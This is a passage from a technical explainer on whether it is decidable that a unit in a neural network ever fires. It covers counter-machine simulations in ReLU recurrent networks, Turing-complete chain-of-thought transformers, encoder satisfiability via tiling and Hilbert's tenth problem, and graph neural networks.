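The state passed around the loop is three whole numbers: the current line $p$ and the counters $c$ and $d$. Schilling and Zimmermann build a small group of units, called a gadget, for each line of the program except STOP. The formulas below do the same job as their gadgets, also with integer weights, but aren't copied from their paper.

Each gadget needs to know whether its line is the current one. For line $\ell$, this unit provides the answer:

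$$a_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(p - \ell) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\ell - p)\big)$$

If $p$ equals $\ell$, both inner terms are 0 and $a_\ell$ is 1. If $p$ is any other whole number, one of the inner terms is at least 1, so $a_\ell$ is 0.

A jump also requires the counter to be 0. The unit $j = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_\ell - c)$ tests both conditions at once, because it is 1 if the program is at line $\ell$ and $c$ is 0, and 0 in all other cases. The gadgets then compute:

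| Instruction at line $\ell$ | New line | New value of $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| INC(c) | $p + a_\ell$ | $c + a_\ell$ |
| DEC(c) | $p + a_\ell$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a_\ell)$ |
| JZ(c, m) | $p + a_\ell + (m - \ell - 1)\,j$ | $c$ |

When $a_\ell$ is 0, the gadget returns the state unchanged. When JZ jumps, $p$ is $\ell$, so the new line is $\ell + 1 + (m - \ell - 1) = m$.

For a program with $k$ lines, the network runs $k - 1$ gadgets in parallel. In each round before STOP, exactly one gadget changes the state and the other $k - 2$ return it unchanged. The network adds up their results and subtracts the old state $k - 2$ times, which leaves the new state. At STOP no gadget changes the state, so the same subtraction leaves the old state.

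### A three-line machine

Consider the program "0: INC(c); 1: JZ(c, 0); 2: STOP". Its network computes

$$p' = p + a_0 + a_1 - 2j, \qquad c' = c + a_0, \qquad d' = d, \qquad j = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - c)$$

We add a unit $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(p - 1)$, which is 0 at lines 0 and 1 and 1 at line 2, so it fires only at line 2, STOP. In round 0, $a_0$ is 1, so the program moves to line 1 and $c$ becomes 1. In round 1, $a_1$ is 1, but $c$ is no longer 0, so $j$ is 0 and the program moves to STOP.

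If line 1 is JZ(d, 0) instead, only one connection in the network changes, and $j$ becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - d)$. Since $d$ is always 0, the program jumps back every time.

| Round | $(p, c, d)$ with JZ(c, 0) | $s$ | $(p, c, d)$ with JZ(d, 0) | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | (1, 2, 0) | 0 |
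| 4 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | (0, 2, 0) | 0 |

In the right-hand run, $c$ keeps growing and $s$ never fires. For a program with $k$ lines, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(p - k + 2)$ fires at some point if and only if the machine reaches STOP. Whether such a unit ever fires is therefore undecidable, and so is the reachability problem.

The networks in Schilling and Zimmermann's proof have integer weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and they always start from (0, 0, 0). Only the width of the layers depends on the program. A single hidden layer is enough if the original layers are placed side by side within it and computed one per round, so that one round of the original network takes seven rounds. As in Siegelmann and Sontag's network, extra units pass a 1 around a ring to mark the rounds in which the output counts. Researchers had simulated two-counter machines with ReLU recurrent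 networks as early as 1996, and Schilling and Zimmermann consider their version useful mainly for teaching.

Using whole numbers avoids fractions but still requires unlimited precision. In the 64-bit format, a counter that reaches $2^{53}$ gets stuck, because adding 1 gives a number that rounds back to $2^{53}$. Packing several counters into one also makes the numbers enormous. A stack of 40 symbols takes 80 binary digits in Siegelmann and Sontag's fractions, but about a trillion digits in a two-counter machine.

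If there is only one starting state, the reachability problem is semi-decidable, since we can run the system and see whether it reaches a target. A realistic set of starting states may be infinite, such as all speeds between 20 and 30 metres per second, so we can't try them one by one. But a ReLU network turns any region bounded by linear inequalities into a finite number of such regions. If the plant does the same, we can compute all the states the system can reach in one round, then in two, and so on, and check each time whether they include a target. Schilling and Zimmermann prove semi-decidability for a wider class of plants by representing the network and the plant as automata that read the digits of real numbers.

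### Writing text in a loop

Language models are transformers, networks that read a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols) and predict the next one. To generate text, the model adds each new token to the end of its input and reads the extended text again. This normally continues until the model produces a special halt token or the text reaches its maximum length (*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, 2026). The tokens that the model writes while working towards an answer are called its chain of thought.

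The control loop passes along three numbers of any size, while the text loop passes along tokens from a finite vocabulary. The text loop's memory can therefore grow only if the text gets longer.

How much a transformer can compute depends on how many of these tokens it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, under some conditions on the architecture, a transformer limited to polynomially many tokens in the length of the input can solve exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time. All of these problems are decidable. With no limit on tokens, transformers can simulate any Turing machine. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that the computation then ends if a special acceptance token appears. Deciding whether that token will ever appear amounts to solving the halting problem.

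### Counting tokens instead of looking them up

Transformers exchange information between positions through attention. At each position, an attention head takes a weighted average of values from the positions so far. The softmax function turns scores into weights, making each weight proportional to $e$ raised to its score, so every weight is positive.

Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) report in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that all earlier proofs of Turing-completeness for chain of thought used hard attention, which puts all the weight on the positions with the highest score. Those proofs simulate a Turing machine directly, so the transformer has to work out where the machine's head is from the tokens so far, which is hard with softmax attention. Jiang and colleagues instead simulate counter machines, which only require counting, and softmax attention is good at that. If all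 positions have the same score, softmax attention weights them equally, so the average of a unit that is 1 on every $a$ and 0 elsewhere is the share of $a$s in the text.

For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that names the rule the machine applied. No unit has to store the counters, because their values can be computed from how many times each token occurs. For example, if a transformer writes "+" whenever the three-line machine carries out INC(c), the value of $c$ is the number of plus signs so far.

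The proof uses a small programming language called C-RASP as an intermediate step. A C-RASP program assigns a truth value or a number to every position in a text. It can test which token stands at a position, count how many positions so far meet a condition, add and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Jiang and colleagues add a chain of thought through a list of rules of the form "write this token if this condition holds at the last position".

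In one of their examples, the program accepts a text of $a$s and $b$s if the number of $a$s is even, which C-RASP can't do without a chain of thought. It uses two extra tokens, which we can call T (for "take away two") and Y (for "yes"), and it keeps track of the number

$$r = (\text{number of } a\text{s}) - 2 \times (\text{number of Ts})$$

The program writes T if $r$ is positive and Y if $r$ is 0. With four $a$s, $r$ goes from 4 to 2 to 0, so the program writes T, T, Y and accepts. With three $a$s, it writes T twice and $r$ becomes −1. No rule applies, so the program rejects the text.

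Jiang and colleagues prove that a softmax transformer can carry out every program of this kind, but they change the standard design in two ways. One is to multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length $n$. In the standard design, a position whose score is higher than the others by a fixed amount $b$ gets the weight $e^b/(e^b + n - 1)$, which shrinks towards 0 as the text grows. The multiplication changes this weight to $n^b/(n^b + n - 1)$, which approaches 1 if $b$ is greater than 1.

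The other change is to allow threshold units, which output 1 for any positive input and 0 otherwise. If a text of length $n$ has one more $a$ than $b$, their shares differ by only $1/n$. ReLU units with fixed weights can magnify this difference only by a fixed factor, so it still shrinks toward zero as the text gets longer. Jiang and colleagues use threshold units in place of steep ReLU networks, which can approximate them as closely as necessary for texts up to any fixed length.

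### What position encodings add

With causal masking alone, each position can attend to itself and to earlier positions, but the attention scores contain no other information about position. Jiang and colleagues show that this is enough to recognize every semi-decidable set of texts that consist of a single repeated letter. It is also enough if the order of the letters doesn't matter, or if the letters always come in blocks in a fixed order, such as all the $a$s before all the $b$s.

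A C-RASP program with a chain of thought cannot recognise palindromes, texts that read the same in both directions. For texts of up to $n$ letters, a finite automaton whose number of states is polynomial in $n$ can simulate any such program. An automaton that recognises palindromes needs a different state for each possible first half, and texts of $a$s and $b$s have $2^{n/2}$ possible first halves.

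Relative position encodings remove this limit by adding a term to the attention score that depends on the two positions involved. Jiang and colleagues use one fixed rule for all machines. When the text has $\ell$ tokens, the rule takes $\ell$ in binary, deletes everything up to and including the first 0, and picks out the positions of the 1s in what remains. For example, 21 is 10101 in binary, which leaves 101, so the rule picks out positions 1 and 3.

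Suppose the input is $aba$. The transformer adds filler tokens until the rule picks out exactly the positions of the $a$s, which happens at length 21. It then writes a marker and more filler until the rule picks out the position of the $b$. This happens at length 25, which is 11001 in binary and leaves 01. The two lengths encode the order of the letters, and the transformer can start simulating a counter machine on them.

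(The paper treats the remaining digits as strings that all have the same length as the input, but its rules don't ensure this. On the input $ab$, the filler for $a$ stops at length 5, which leaves only the string 1 instead of 10. If the counter machine reads the digits as sets of positions instead, the proof works.)

With these encodings, softmax transformers with a chain of thought can recognise every semi-decidable set of texts, so they are Turing-complete. The construction in this proof is impractical, since an input of 40 letters needs more than two trillion filler tokens.

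### The training experiments

The theorems also cover an idealised form of learning. Roughly, a procedure that fits all inputs up to some length and prefers simpler transformers will eventually find one that is correct at every length.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on five arithmetic tasks: prime numbers, powers of two, division, greatest common divisors and multiplication. The training inputs had up to 100 symbols, and some test inputs were longer. The transformers had to reproduce the entire run of a counter machine, and an answer counted as correct only if every token matched. The table gives the range of accuracy across the five tasks, in per cent.

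| Way of writing numbers | 1–100 symbols | 101–200 symbols | 201–300 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unary (5 is $aaaaa$), no position encodings | 99.90–100 | 99.96–100 | 99.70–100 |
| Binary, relative position encodings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Binary, no position encodings | 64.40–95.00 | 0.02–0.40 | 0 |

The transformers that failed were larger than the others, with six layers instead of one to four, so a lack of size doesn't explain the failure. The results match the theory well, but they come from short runs. The unary runs have one step per input symbol, and the training data included every step. The experiments therefore don't show whether training would produce a transformer that simulates a machine for millions of steps, or one that learns such a procedure without being shown the steps.

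### A halting neuron in a transformer

The following argument is a derivation from Jiang and colleagues' theorem, not a result in their paper.

We can number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and form the set that contains the text $a^n$ (the letter $a$ repeated $n$ times) exactly when program $n$ halts. This set is semi-decidable, because we can run program $n$ and wait for it to halt. Its texts use only one letter, so by the theorem there is a transformer with only causal masking that accepts exactly these texts. Wherever the counter machine that the transformer simulates has no rule to apply, we add one that sends it into an endless loop, so the transformer always has a next token to write.

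In the construction, the last layer has a unit $u_\tau$ for each token $\tau$, which is 1 when the transformer chooses that token and 0 otherwise. We add one more unit, which sums over the tokens that signal acceptance:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\tau \text{ accepting}} u_\tau\Big)$$

On the prompt $a^n$, the unit $h$ stays at 0 until the simulated machine reaches an accepting state, and then it fires. If program $n$ never halts, $h$ never fires. An algorithm that determined for every $n$ whether $h$ ever fires would solve the halting problem, so this question is undecidable. The transformer, its weights and the unit are all fixed, and only the length of the prompt varies.

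Whether any prompt makes such a unit fire is also undecidable over the family of all such transformers. As with recurrent networks, the simulated machine can ignore its input and run a fixed program, so $h$ fires either on every prompt or on none.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires that the transformer can generate text forever, attend to all of it, and compute precisely enough to tell the counts apart. In a text of a million tokens, a difference of one token changes a share by one part in a million, so the required precision grows with the length of the text. The model must also always choose the token with the highest score instead of sampling at random.

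Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that results with growing context or precision describe a family of ever larger models rather than a single deployable model. Jiang and colleagues' transformer has one fixed set of weights for all lengths, but no real computer could run it at every length.

The changes to softmax attention also matter. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) study transformers without these changes and prove that changing one token, other than the last, in a text of $n$ tokens changes the output of a transformer with $L$ layers by at most a constant times $(\ln n)^{L-1}/n$. This bound shrinks to 0 as the text grows. Even with unlimited precision, such a transformer can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length if the token it chooses must always lead the others by some fixed margin. This doesn't contradict Jiang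 and colleagues, because the proof assumes bounded attention scores and units without sudden jumps. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a standard transformer with unlimited precision is Turing-complete when no margin is required.

A transformer can avoid growing precision if its context is long enough. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, simulate machines whose memory is a queue. In outline, the transformer copies the tape over and over, each time reading the token a fixed distance back and changing only what the current move changes. This takes no counting, so a constant number of bits per value is enough, but the context has to be as long as the tape. The halting question, again a derivation, becomes whether the halting unit fires at some context length. If the simulated machine loops whenever it runs out of tape, the answer is yes exactly when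 the machine halts with unlimited tape, so this question is undecidable.

Part of the loop can also run inside the network. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) describes transformers that run the same block of layers $L$ times before writing each token, with each pass simulating one step of a queue machine. The text then shows only every $L$-th state, so a unit may fire at a step that doesn't appear in the text.

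Finally, the memory can lie outside the transformer. Qiao and colleagues show that an agent built from finite-precision transformers can simulate any Turing machine if it can read and write an external memory of unlimited size. In each cycle, one transformer checks whether the simulated machine has reached its halting state. A unit that is positive only when this check succeeds would also be a halting neuron, and no algorithm could determine for every such agent whether that unit ever fires.

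## Can it be undecidable whether a unit in a transformer fires on some input?

A transformer that reads a text once and writes nothing always finishes, so we can check whether a unit fires on a particular text by running the transformer on it. But texts can be arbitrarily long, so there are infinitely many of them, and no algorithm can determine, for every transformer, whether a given unit fires on at least one of them.

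Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study encoders, which are transformers where every position can attend to every other, including later ones. Their encoders read a whole text and return one number, the value of an output unit at the last position. An encoder accepts the text if this number is 1. The satisfiability problem is to determine whether a given encoder accepts at least one text, or equivalently, whether its output unit is ever 1.

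Many questions about a network's general behaviour reduce to satisfiability. For example, suppose an encoder should accept a text only if a value follows every key in it. To verify this, we must check whether the encoder accepts any text that breaks the rule.

Satisfiability is semi-decidable, because we can try all texts in order of length until the encoder accepts one. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange use a reduction from a tiling problem to prove that satisfiability is undecidable.

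### Tiles in a triangle

A tiling system has a finite set of tile types, an initial tile, a final tile, and two lists of permitted pairs, H and V. The pair (s, t) is in H if t may go directly to the right of s, and in V if t may go directly below s.

The tiles fill a triangle with one tile in row 0, two in row 1, three in row 2 and so on. The problem is to determine whether any triangle, of any size, obeys both lists and has the initial tile at the top and the final tile at the right end of the last row.

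This problem is undecidable because a triangle can record the run of a Turing machine, with one row for each moment. Each tile shows three neighbouring squares of the tape. Adjacent tiles in a row overlap, and H ensures that they agree. V ensures that each row follows from the one above according to the machine's table. Three squares per tile are enough because the head moves only one square at a time, so a square's new content depends only on that square and its two neighbours. The triangle is wide enough because a machine that starts at the left end of a blank tape can change at most $i$ squares in $i$ moves. When the machine halts, H can carry a mark to the end of the row, so that the final tile can appear there.

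We give a triangle to an encoder by writing its rows one after another, with one symbol for each kind of tile. The text starts with the one tile in row 0, then the two tiles in row 1, the three in row 2, and so on.

For each tiling system, the reduction builds a four-layer encoder that accepts a text exactly when the text represents a correct triangle.

### Finding the row and column

The encoder has to work out where each tile belongs in the triangle. We number the positions in the text from 0. The embedding gives each position $p$ five numbers: a marker that is 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else, a constant 1, the position $p$ itself, the number of the tile, and the running sum

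$$s(p) = 0 + 1 + \ldots + p = \frac{p(p+1)}{2}$$

Row $r$ begins at position $s(r)$, because the rows above it contain $1 + 2 + \ldots + r$ tiles. The tile at position $p$ is therefore in the last row $r$ for which $s(r)$ is at most $p$, and its column is $p - s(r)$.

The attention heads use hardmax, a form of hard attention that splits the weight equally between all positions with the highest score. In the first layer, position $p$ gives position $q$ the score

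$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(s(q) - p)$$

This is 0 if $s(q)$ is at most $p$, and negative otherwise. The head therefore attends to positions 0 to $r$ and averages the marker over them. Since the marker is 1 at only one of these $r + 1$ positions, the average is $y = 1/(r+1)$.

The second layer turns this fraction into the row number. Position $p$ gives position $q$ the score

$$-\,\lvert\, y\,(q+1) - 1 \,\rvert$$

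which is 0 only if $q = r$. The head copies $q$ and $s(q)$ from that position, so position $p$ now has its row $r$ and the row's starting point $s(r)$. A ReLU unit computes the column, $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(p - s(r))$. This step needs attention because ReLU units can't multiply $y$ by $q$, whereas attention scores contain products of values from two positions.

(In the paper's own proof, the positions start from 1, and the first tile ends up in row 1 instead of row 0. Counting from 0 fixes this.)

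### Checking the rules

The third layer has three heads. From position $p$ in row $r$, they look up the previous tile at $p - 1$, the next tile at $p + 1$, and the tile below at $p + r + 1$. Row $r$ has $r + 1$ tiles, so the tile in the same column of the next row is $r + 1$ places later in the text. To attend to a position $f$, a head gives each position $q$ the score $-\lvert f - q\rvert$. If position $f$ doesn't exist, the head attends to the nearest one that does. The first tile is therefore its own previous tile and the last tile is its own next tile, so the encoder can recognise both ends of the text.

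Small ReLU networks then check five rules at every position:

| Rule | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| The column equals the row, so the last row is complete | Last position |
| The tile is the initial tile | First position |
| The tile is the final tile | Last position |
| The tile and the next one are a pair in H | Positions whose column is less than their row |
| The tile and the one below are a pair in V | Positions where the third head finds a tile in a later row |

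For each rule, let $v$ be 1 if the position breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be 0 if the rule applies there and 1 if it doesn't. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(v - g)$ outputs 1 exactly when the rule applies at the position and the position breaks it.

To look up a pair $(a, b)$ in H, we can use a sum with one term for each pair $(s, t)$ in the list:

$$v = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \sum_{(s,t) \in H} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \lvert a - s\rvert - \lvert b - t\rvert\big)\Big)$$

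The term for $(s, t)$ is 1 if $a = s$ and $b = t$, and 0 for any other pair of tile numbers. So $v$ is 0 if the pair $(a, b)$ is in the list and 1 if it isn't. This formula serves the same purpose as the paper's network, and the same method works for V.

In the fourth layer, the last position averages the number of violations over the whole text. If the average is $m$, the output unit has the value $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - m)$, which is 1 exactly when there are no violations.

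Only the checks in the third layer depend on the tiling system, and a program can generate them from the system's lists. The construction is therefore a reduction, and satisfiability is undecidable.

### A triangle with three rows

Suppose there are two kinds of tile, white (W) and black (B), and that neighbouring tiles must have different colours, both within a row and between rows. H and V then both contain the pairs (W, B) and (B, W). The initial and final tiles are both white. One correct triangle has the rows W, BW and WBW, so the text is WBWWBW. The encoder computes these values:

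| Position | Tile | Running sum | First layer | Row | Column | Next tile at | Tile below at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | W | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | W | 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | W | 6 | 1/3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | none |
| 4 | B | 10 | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | none |
| 5 | W | 15 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 | none | none |

At position 2, for example, the running sums of positions 0 and 1 are at most 2, so the first layer gives 1/2 and the tile is in row 1. Row 1 starts at position 1, so the column is 2 − 1 = 1. The tile below, at position 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, is black, so the vertical rule holds. The next tile in the text is white too, but it belongs to the next row, so the horizontal rule doesn't apply. None of the six positions breaks a rule, so the output is 1.

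If we change position 4 to W, there are three violations. Positions 3 and 4 break the horizontal rule and position 2 breaks the vertical one. The average is 3/6, and the output is 1/2.

If the final tile has to be black instead, the encoder never accepts any text. The colours alternate in both directions, so a tile is white whenever its row and column numbers add up to an even number. The last tile of a complete triangle has equal row and column numbers, so it is always white. This argument proves that the encoder accepts no text, which searching through texts could never do.

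### Keeping the unit at zero

The output unit reaches 1 only on correct triangles, but it can be positive on others. A checkerboard triangle of $n$ tiles with a black final tile has only one violation, so the output is $1 - 1/n$, which is positive and approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange note that the results also hold for other thresholds, but this output unit does not work for the usual threshold of zero.

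A small change to the last layer solves the problem, though this change is derived here and is not in the paper. We use the number of violations at a position as its attention score. Hardmax then attends only to the positions with the most violations, so averaging their violation counts gives the largest count at any position, $m$. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - m)$ is 1 on a correct triangle and 0 on every other text. The unit has the same value at every position, so it doesn't matter whether we ask if it fires at the last position or at any position. No algorithm can determine, for every encoder, whether such a unit ever fires.

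### What the proof assumes

The encoders in this proof differ from real transformers in several ways. They use hardmax instead of softmax, and they apply a ReLU network to the attention scores. Their embedding also supplies the running sum of the positions, which grows without limit. Much of the geometry in the proof relies on this sum.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that satisfiability stays undecidable even if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length $n$. The largest values in the proof are the running sums, which are at most about $n^2/2$. The proof uses roughly $4 \log_2 n$ bits per value, or about 80 for a text of a million tiles.

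The texts can be very long. A machine that halts after a million moves corresponds to a triangle with about 500 billion tiles.

### Softmax and polynomial equations

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether satisfiability is also undecidable with softmax. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is, even for transformers with two attention layers, no position encodings and no masking. In this paper, a transformer accepts a text exactly when its output is greater than 0, that is, when its output unit fires.

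Without position encodings or masking, the order of the letters has no effect on the result, so a text amounts to a list of whole numbers giving how often each letter occurs. This suits a reduction from Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of determining whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved this problem undecidable, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson.

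Take the equation $x^2 = 2y^2 + 1$. Let $x$ be the number of $a$s in the text and $y$ the number of $b$s. The transformer adds an end marker, so a text of $n$ letters has $n + 1$ positions. It then checks the equation in four steps:

1. The first attention layer gives every position the same score, so it computes each symbol's share of the text: $x/(n+1)$ for the $a$s, $y/(n+1)$ for the $b$s and $1/(n+1)$ for the end marker.
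2. Let $u$ be 1 on every $a$ and 0 elsewhere. The ReLU unit $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac{x}{n+1} + u - 1\big)$ is then $x/(n+1)$ on every $a$ and 0 elsewhere. This is the same trick that switches stack operations on and off in recurrent networks.
3. The second attention layer averages this unit over all positions. Since $x$ of them have the value $x/(n+1)$, the result is $x^2/(n+1)^2$. The layer computes $y^2/(n+1)^2$ and $1/(n+1)^2$ in the same way.
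4. Let $d = x^2 - 2y^2 - 1$, which is 0 exactly when the equation holds. A last ReLU network computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{1}{(n+1)^2} - \frac{\lvert d \rvert}{(n+1)^2}\right)$$

Because $d$ is a whole number, $h$ is positive only if $d$ is 0. On the text $aaabb$, the first layer gives 1/2 for the $a$s and 1/3 for the $b$s, and the second gives 1/4 and 1/9. Here $d$ is 9 − 8 − 1 = 0, so $h$ is 1/36 and the unit fires. On $aab$, $d$ is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, so $h$ is 0.

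Equations with higher powers need extra letters but no extra layers. To express $x^3$, for example, we introduce a letter whose count $z$ has to equal $x^2$, and replace $x^3$ with $zx$. This turns any polynomial equation into several equations with at most two factors in each term. If a term has fewer than two factors, we multiply it by the number of end markers, which is always 1, so that all terms have the same denominator. Then $h$ subtracts the error of every equation, and it fires exactly on the texts whose letter counts solve them all. An algorithm that could tell whether $h$ ever fires would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem. (The formula for $h$ is a shortcut, but the multiplication by averaging comes from the paper.)

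The question can be undecidable even for one fixed transformer. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues show that two layers are enough to represent any semi-decidable condition on letter counts, if the text may also contain additional letters. Since halting is semi-decidable, some fixed transformer has a unit that fires on $a^n$ followed by some string of additional letters exactly when program number $n$ halts. So no algorithm can determine for every prompt $a^n$ whether such a continuation makes the unit fire.

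These transformers are otherwise quite weak. For instance, they can't tell whether a text contains an even number of $a$s.

### One layer or two

The result doesn't extend to a single layer of average-hard attention, the hardmax attention from the tiling proof. Without position encodings, one such layer averages the letter counts only once, so it can't multiply them. It accepts a text when the counts satisfy a certain combination of linear inequalities, such as $2x > 3y + 1$. An algorithm can determine whether any whole numbers satisfy such a combination, so satisfiability is decidable. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues left the case of a single softmax layer open. Softmax weights are proportional to powers of $e$, so the coefficients in the inequalities need not be rational.

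(A similar jump in difficulty occurs when prompts have a maximum length, as Feng and Stiller (2026) show in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*.)

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues also trained softmax transformers to recognise texts in which the number of $b$s is at most the $k$-th power of the number of $a$s, for $k$ from 1 to 5. The training texts had up to 500 letters. Accuracy was about 99% on new texts of the same lengths and between 94% and 97% on texts of 501 to 1,000 letters. This is only weak evidence that the transformers learned to compute powers. For $k = 5$, every text of up to 1,000 letters with at least four $a$s meets the condition, because $4^5$ is 1,024. A transformer can classify these texts correctly by checking for four $a$s and handling texts with fewer $a$s separately.

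### Programs that can only count

Undecidability also arises for C-RASP, the counting language from the proof that softmax transformers with a chain of thought are Turing-complete. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no algorithm can determine whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one text, even if the program nests its counts only two deep. The same is true of two-layer transformers that keep a fixed number of bits per value outside attention but don't round inside it, because they accept the same sets of texts as these programs.

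The proof again uses Hilbert's tenth problem. A C-RASP program can't multiply two counts, but it can check a multiplication that the text spells out. For example, this text represents 2 × 3 = 6:

$$xx\;\; zzyZZY\;\; zzyZZY\;\; zzyZZY$$

It contains two $x$s, three $y$s and six $z$s. The capital letters are there only to help the program compare the blocks. The program checks that the $x$s come first, that $y$ and $Y$ alternate, and that each $z$ and $Z$ is in the right kind of block. It also checks that the number of $z$s so far minus the number of $Z$s so far equals the number of $x$s at every $y$ and zero at every $Y$. Each block of $z$s must therefore be as long as the block of $x$s, so the total number of $z$s is the product of the numbers of $x$s and $y$s. These checks only add, subtract and compare counts.

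Any polynomial equation can be broken down into multiplications, additions and constants. The text has one section for each of these, and the program must also check that every variable has the same value wherever it appears.

No computable function of a program's size bounds the length of its shortest accepted text, because otherwise we could decide whether the program accepts any text by running it on every text up to that length. The same is true of the shortest activating text in any of the undecidable cases above.

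Yang and colleagues are mainly interested in what this means for learning. Suppose we know that some C-RASP program of at most a given size labelled a set of training texts. No algorithm can calculate how long the training texts must be to determine the correct behaviour on texts of every length.

Particular programs can still be easy to check. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) translates C-RASP into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which each variable is an endless stream of values. A count becomes a stream that goes up by 1 whenever its condition holds. The paper then uses an existing model checker, a program that searches for a proof that a property always holds or for an input that violates it. The checker can test whether a program accepts any text at all, or whether two programs accept the same texts. The benchmarks are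 short programs for tasks such as recognising balanced brackets. Finding a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total for each benchmark. This is compatible with the theorem, which implies only that any such tool fails on some programs.

### Attention to a single position

The undecidability proofs for softmax and C-RASP rely on counting, which attention makes possible by averaging over many positions. In a unique-hard-attention transformer, each head attends to exactly one position. If several positions tie for the highest score, the head chooses either the leftmost or the rightmost. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that satisfiability is decidable for these transformers, but extremely hard.

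It is decidable because every such transformer accepts the same texts as some finite automaton. We can construct the automaton and mark every state it can reach, as in the algorithm for finding useless states. The automaton accepts some text exactly when one of the marked states is an accepting state.

The difficulty is that the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the size of the transformer. For example, $2^{2^n}$ is about 4 billion for $n = 5$ and has 309 digits for $n = 10$. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that a formula of only exponential size, in a logic about earlier and later positions, can describe the same texts. This gives an algorithm that uses memory exponential in the size of the transformer. They also prove that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with exponential memory.

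In the hardness proof, a small transformer checks the run of a Turing machine with about $2^N$ tape squares. The text labels each square with an $N$-digit binary number, so attention heads can find the same square at the previous step by matching digits. The run can be so long that the shortest accepted text has doubly exponential length. But the number of digits limits the size of the tape, so the machine has only finitely many configurations. It must either halt or repeat a configuration, which makes its halting problem decidable. In the tiling problem, the rows of the triangles can be any length.

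### Networks that read graphs

The input to a graph neural network is a graph of any size, made up of nodes and arrows between them. Each node has one or more numbers, which at the start encode its colours. In every layer, a node combines its own numbers with sums over other nodes. With one number $x(v)$ for each node $v$, a layer computes

$$x'(v) = f\Big(c\,x(v) + a \sum_{v \to u} x(u) + b \sum_{u \to v} x(u) + r \sum_{\text{all } u} x(u) + k\Big)$$

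The first two sums cover the nodes that $v$ points to and the nodes that point to $v$. The third sum, called the global readout, covers the whole graph. The letters $c$, $a$, $b$, $r$ and $k$ are fixed weights, and $f$ is the activation function.

Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, ask whether a given network accepts some node of some graph. It accepts a node if a particular unit has a value of at least 1/2 there after the last layer, and other thresholds lead to the same results. The answer depends on the activation function and on which sums the network uses:

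| Sums in each layer | Clipped units | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing arrows only | Decidable | Decidable |
| Arrows in both directions | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Outgoing arrows and global readout | Open | Undecidable |
| Both directions and global readout | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The clipped units are the same as in Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, with values between 0 and 1. If their weights are rational, each unit can take only finitely many values, even though there are infinitely many graphs. For example, a unit that adds 1/5 for every neighbour can only be 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 or 1. A logical formula that counts neighbours can therefore describe exactly when a unit takes each value. Without a global readout, these formulas belong to a logic for which satisfiability is decidable. The argument fails for irrational weights, which can give a clipped unit infinitely many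 values, and for ReLU units, whose values have no upper limit.

A global readout lets the network check multiplications. A graph with two red nodes, three green nodes and six blue nodes can represent 2 × 3 = 6. Each red node has arrows to three blue nodes, and each blue node receives one arrow. The network checks that every red node points to as many blue nodes as there are green nodes in the whole graph, and that exactly one red node points to each blue node. If both conditions hold, the number of blue nodes is the number of red nodes times the number of green nodes. This reduces Hilbert's tenth problem to the question about graph networks.

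The construction needs the global readout to count the green nodes. It also needs arrows in both directions, because the red nodes use their outgoing arrows and the blue nodes use their incoming ones. It therefore doesn't settle the case of clipped units with a global readout and only outgoing arrows, a case Benedikt and colleagues leave open.

They also ask whether a network accepts every node of some graph. The answers are the same as in the table, except that this question is open for ReLU units with outgoing arrows only.

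## Which questions about a unit does Rice's theorem cover?

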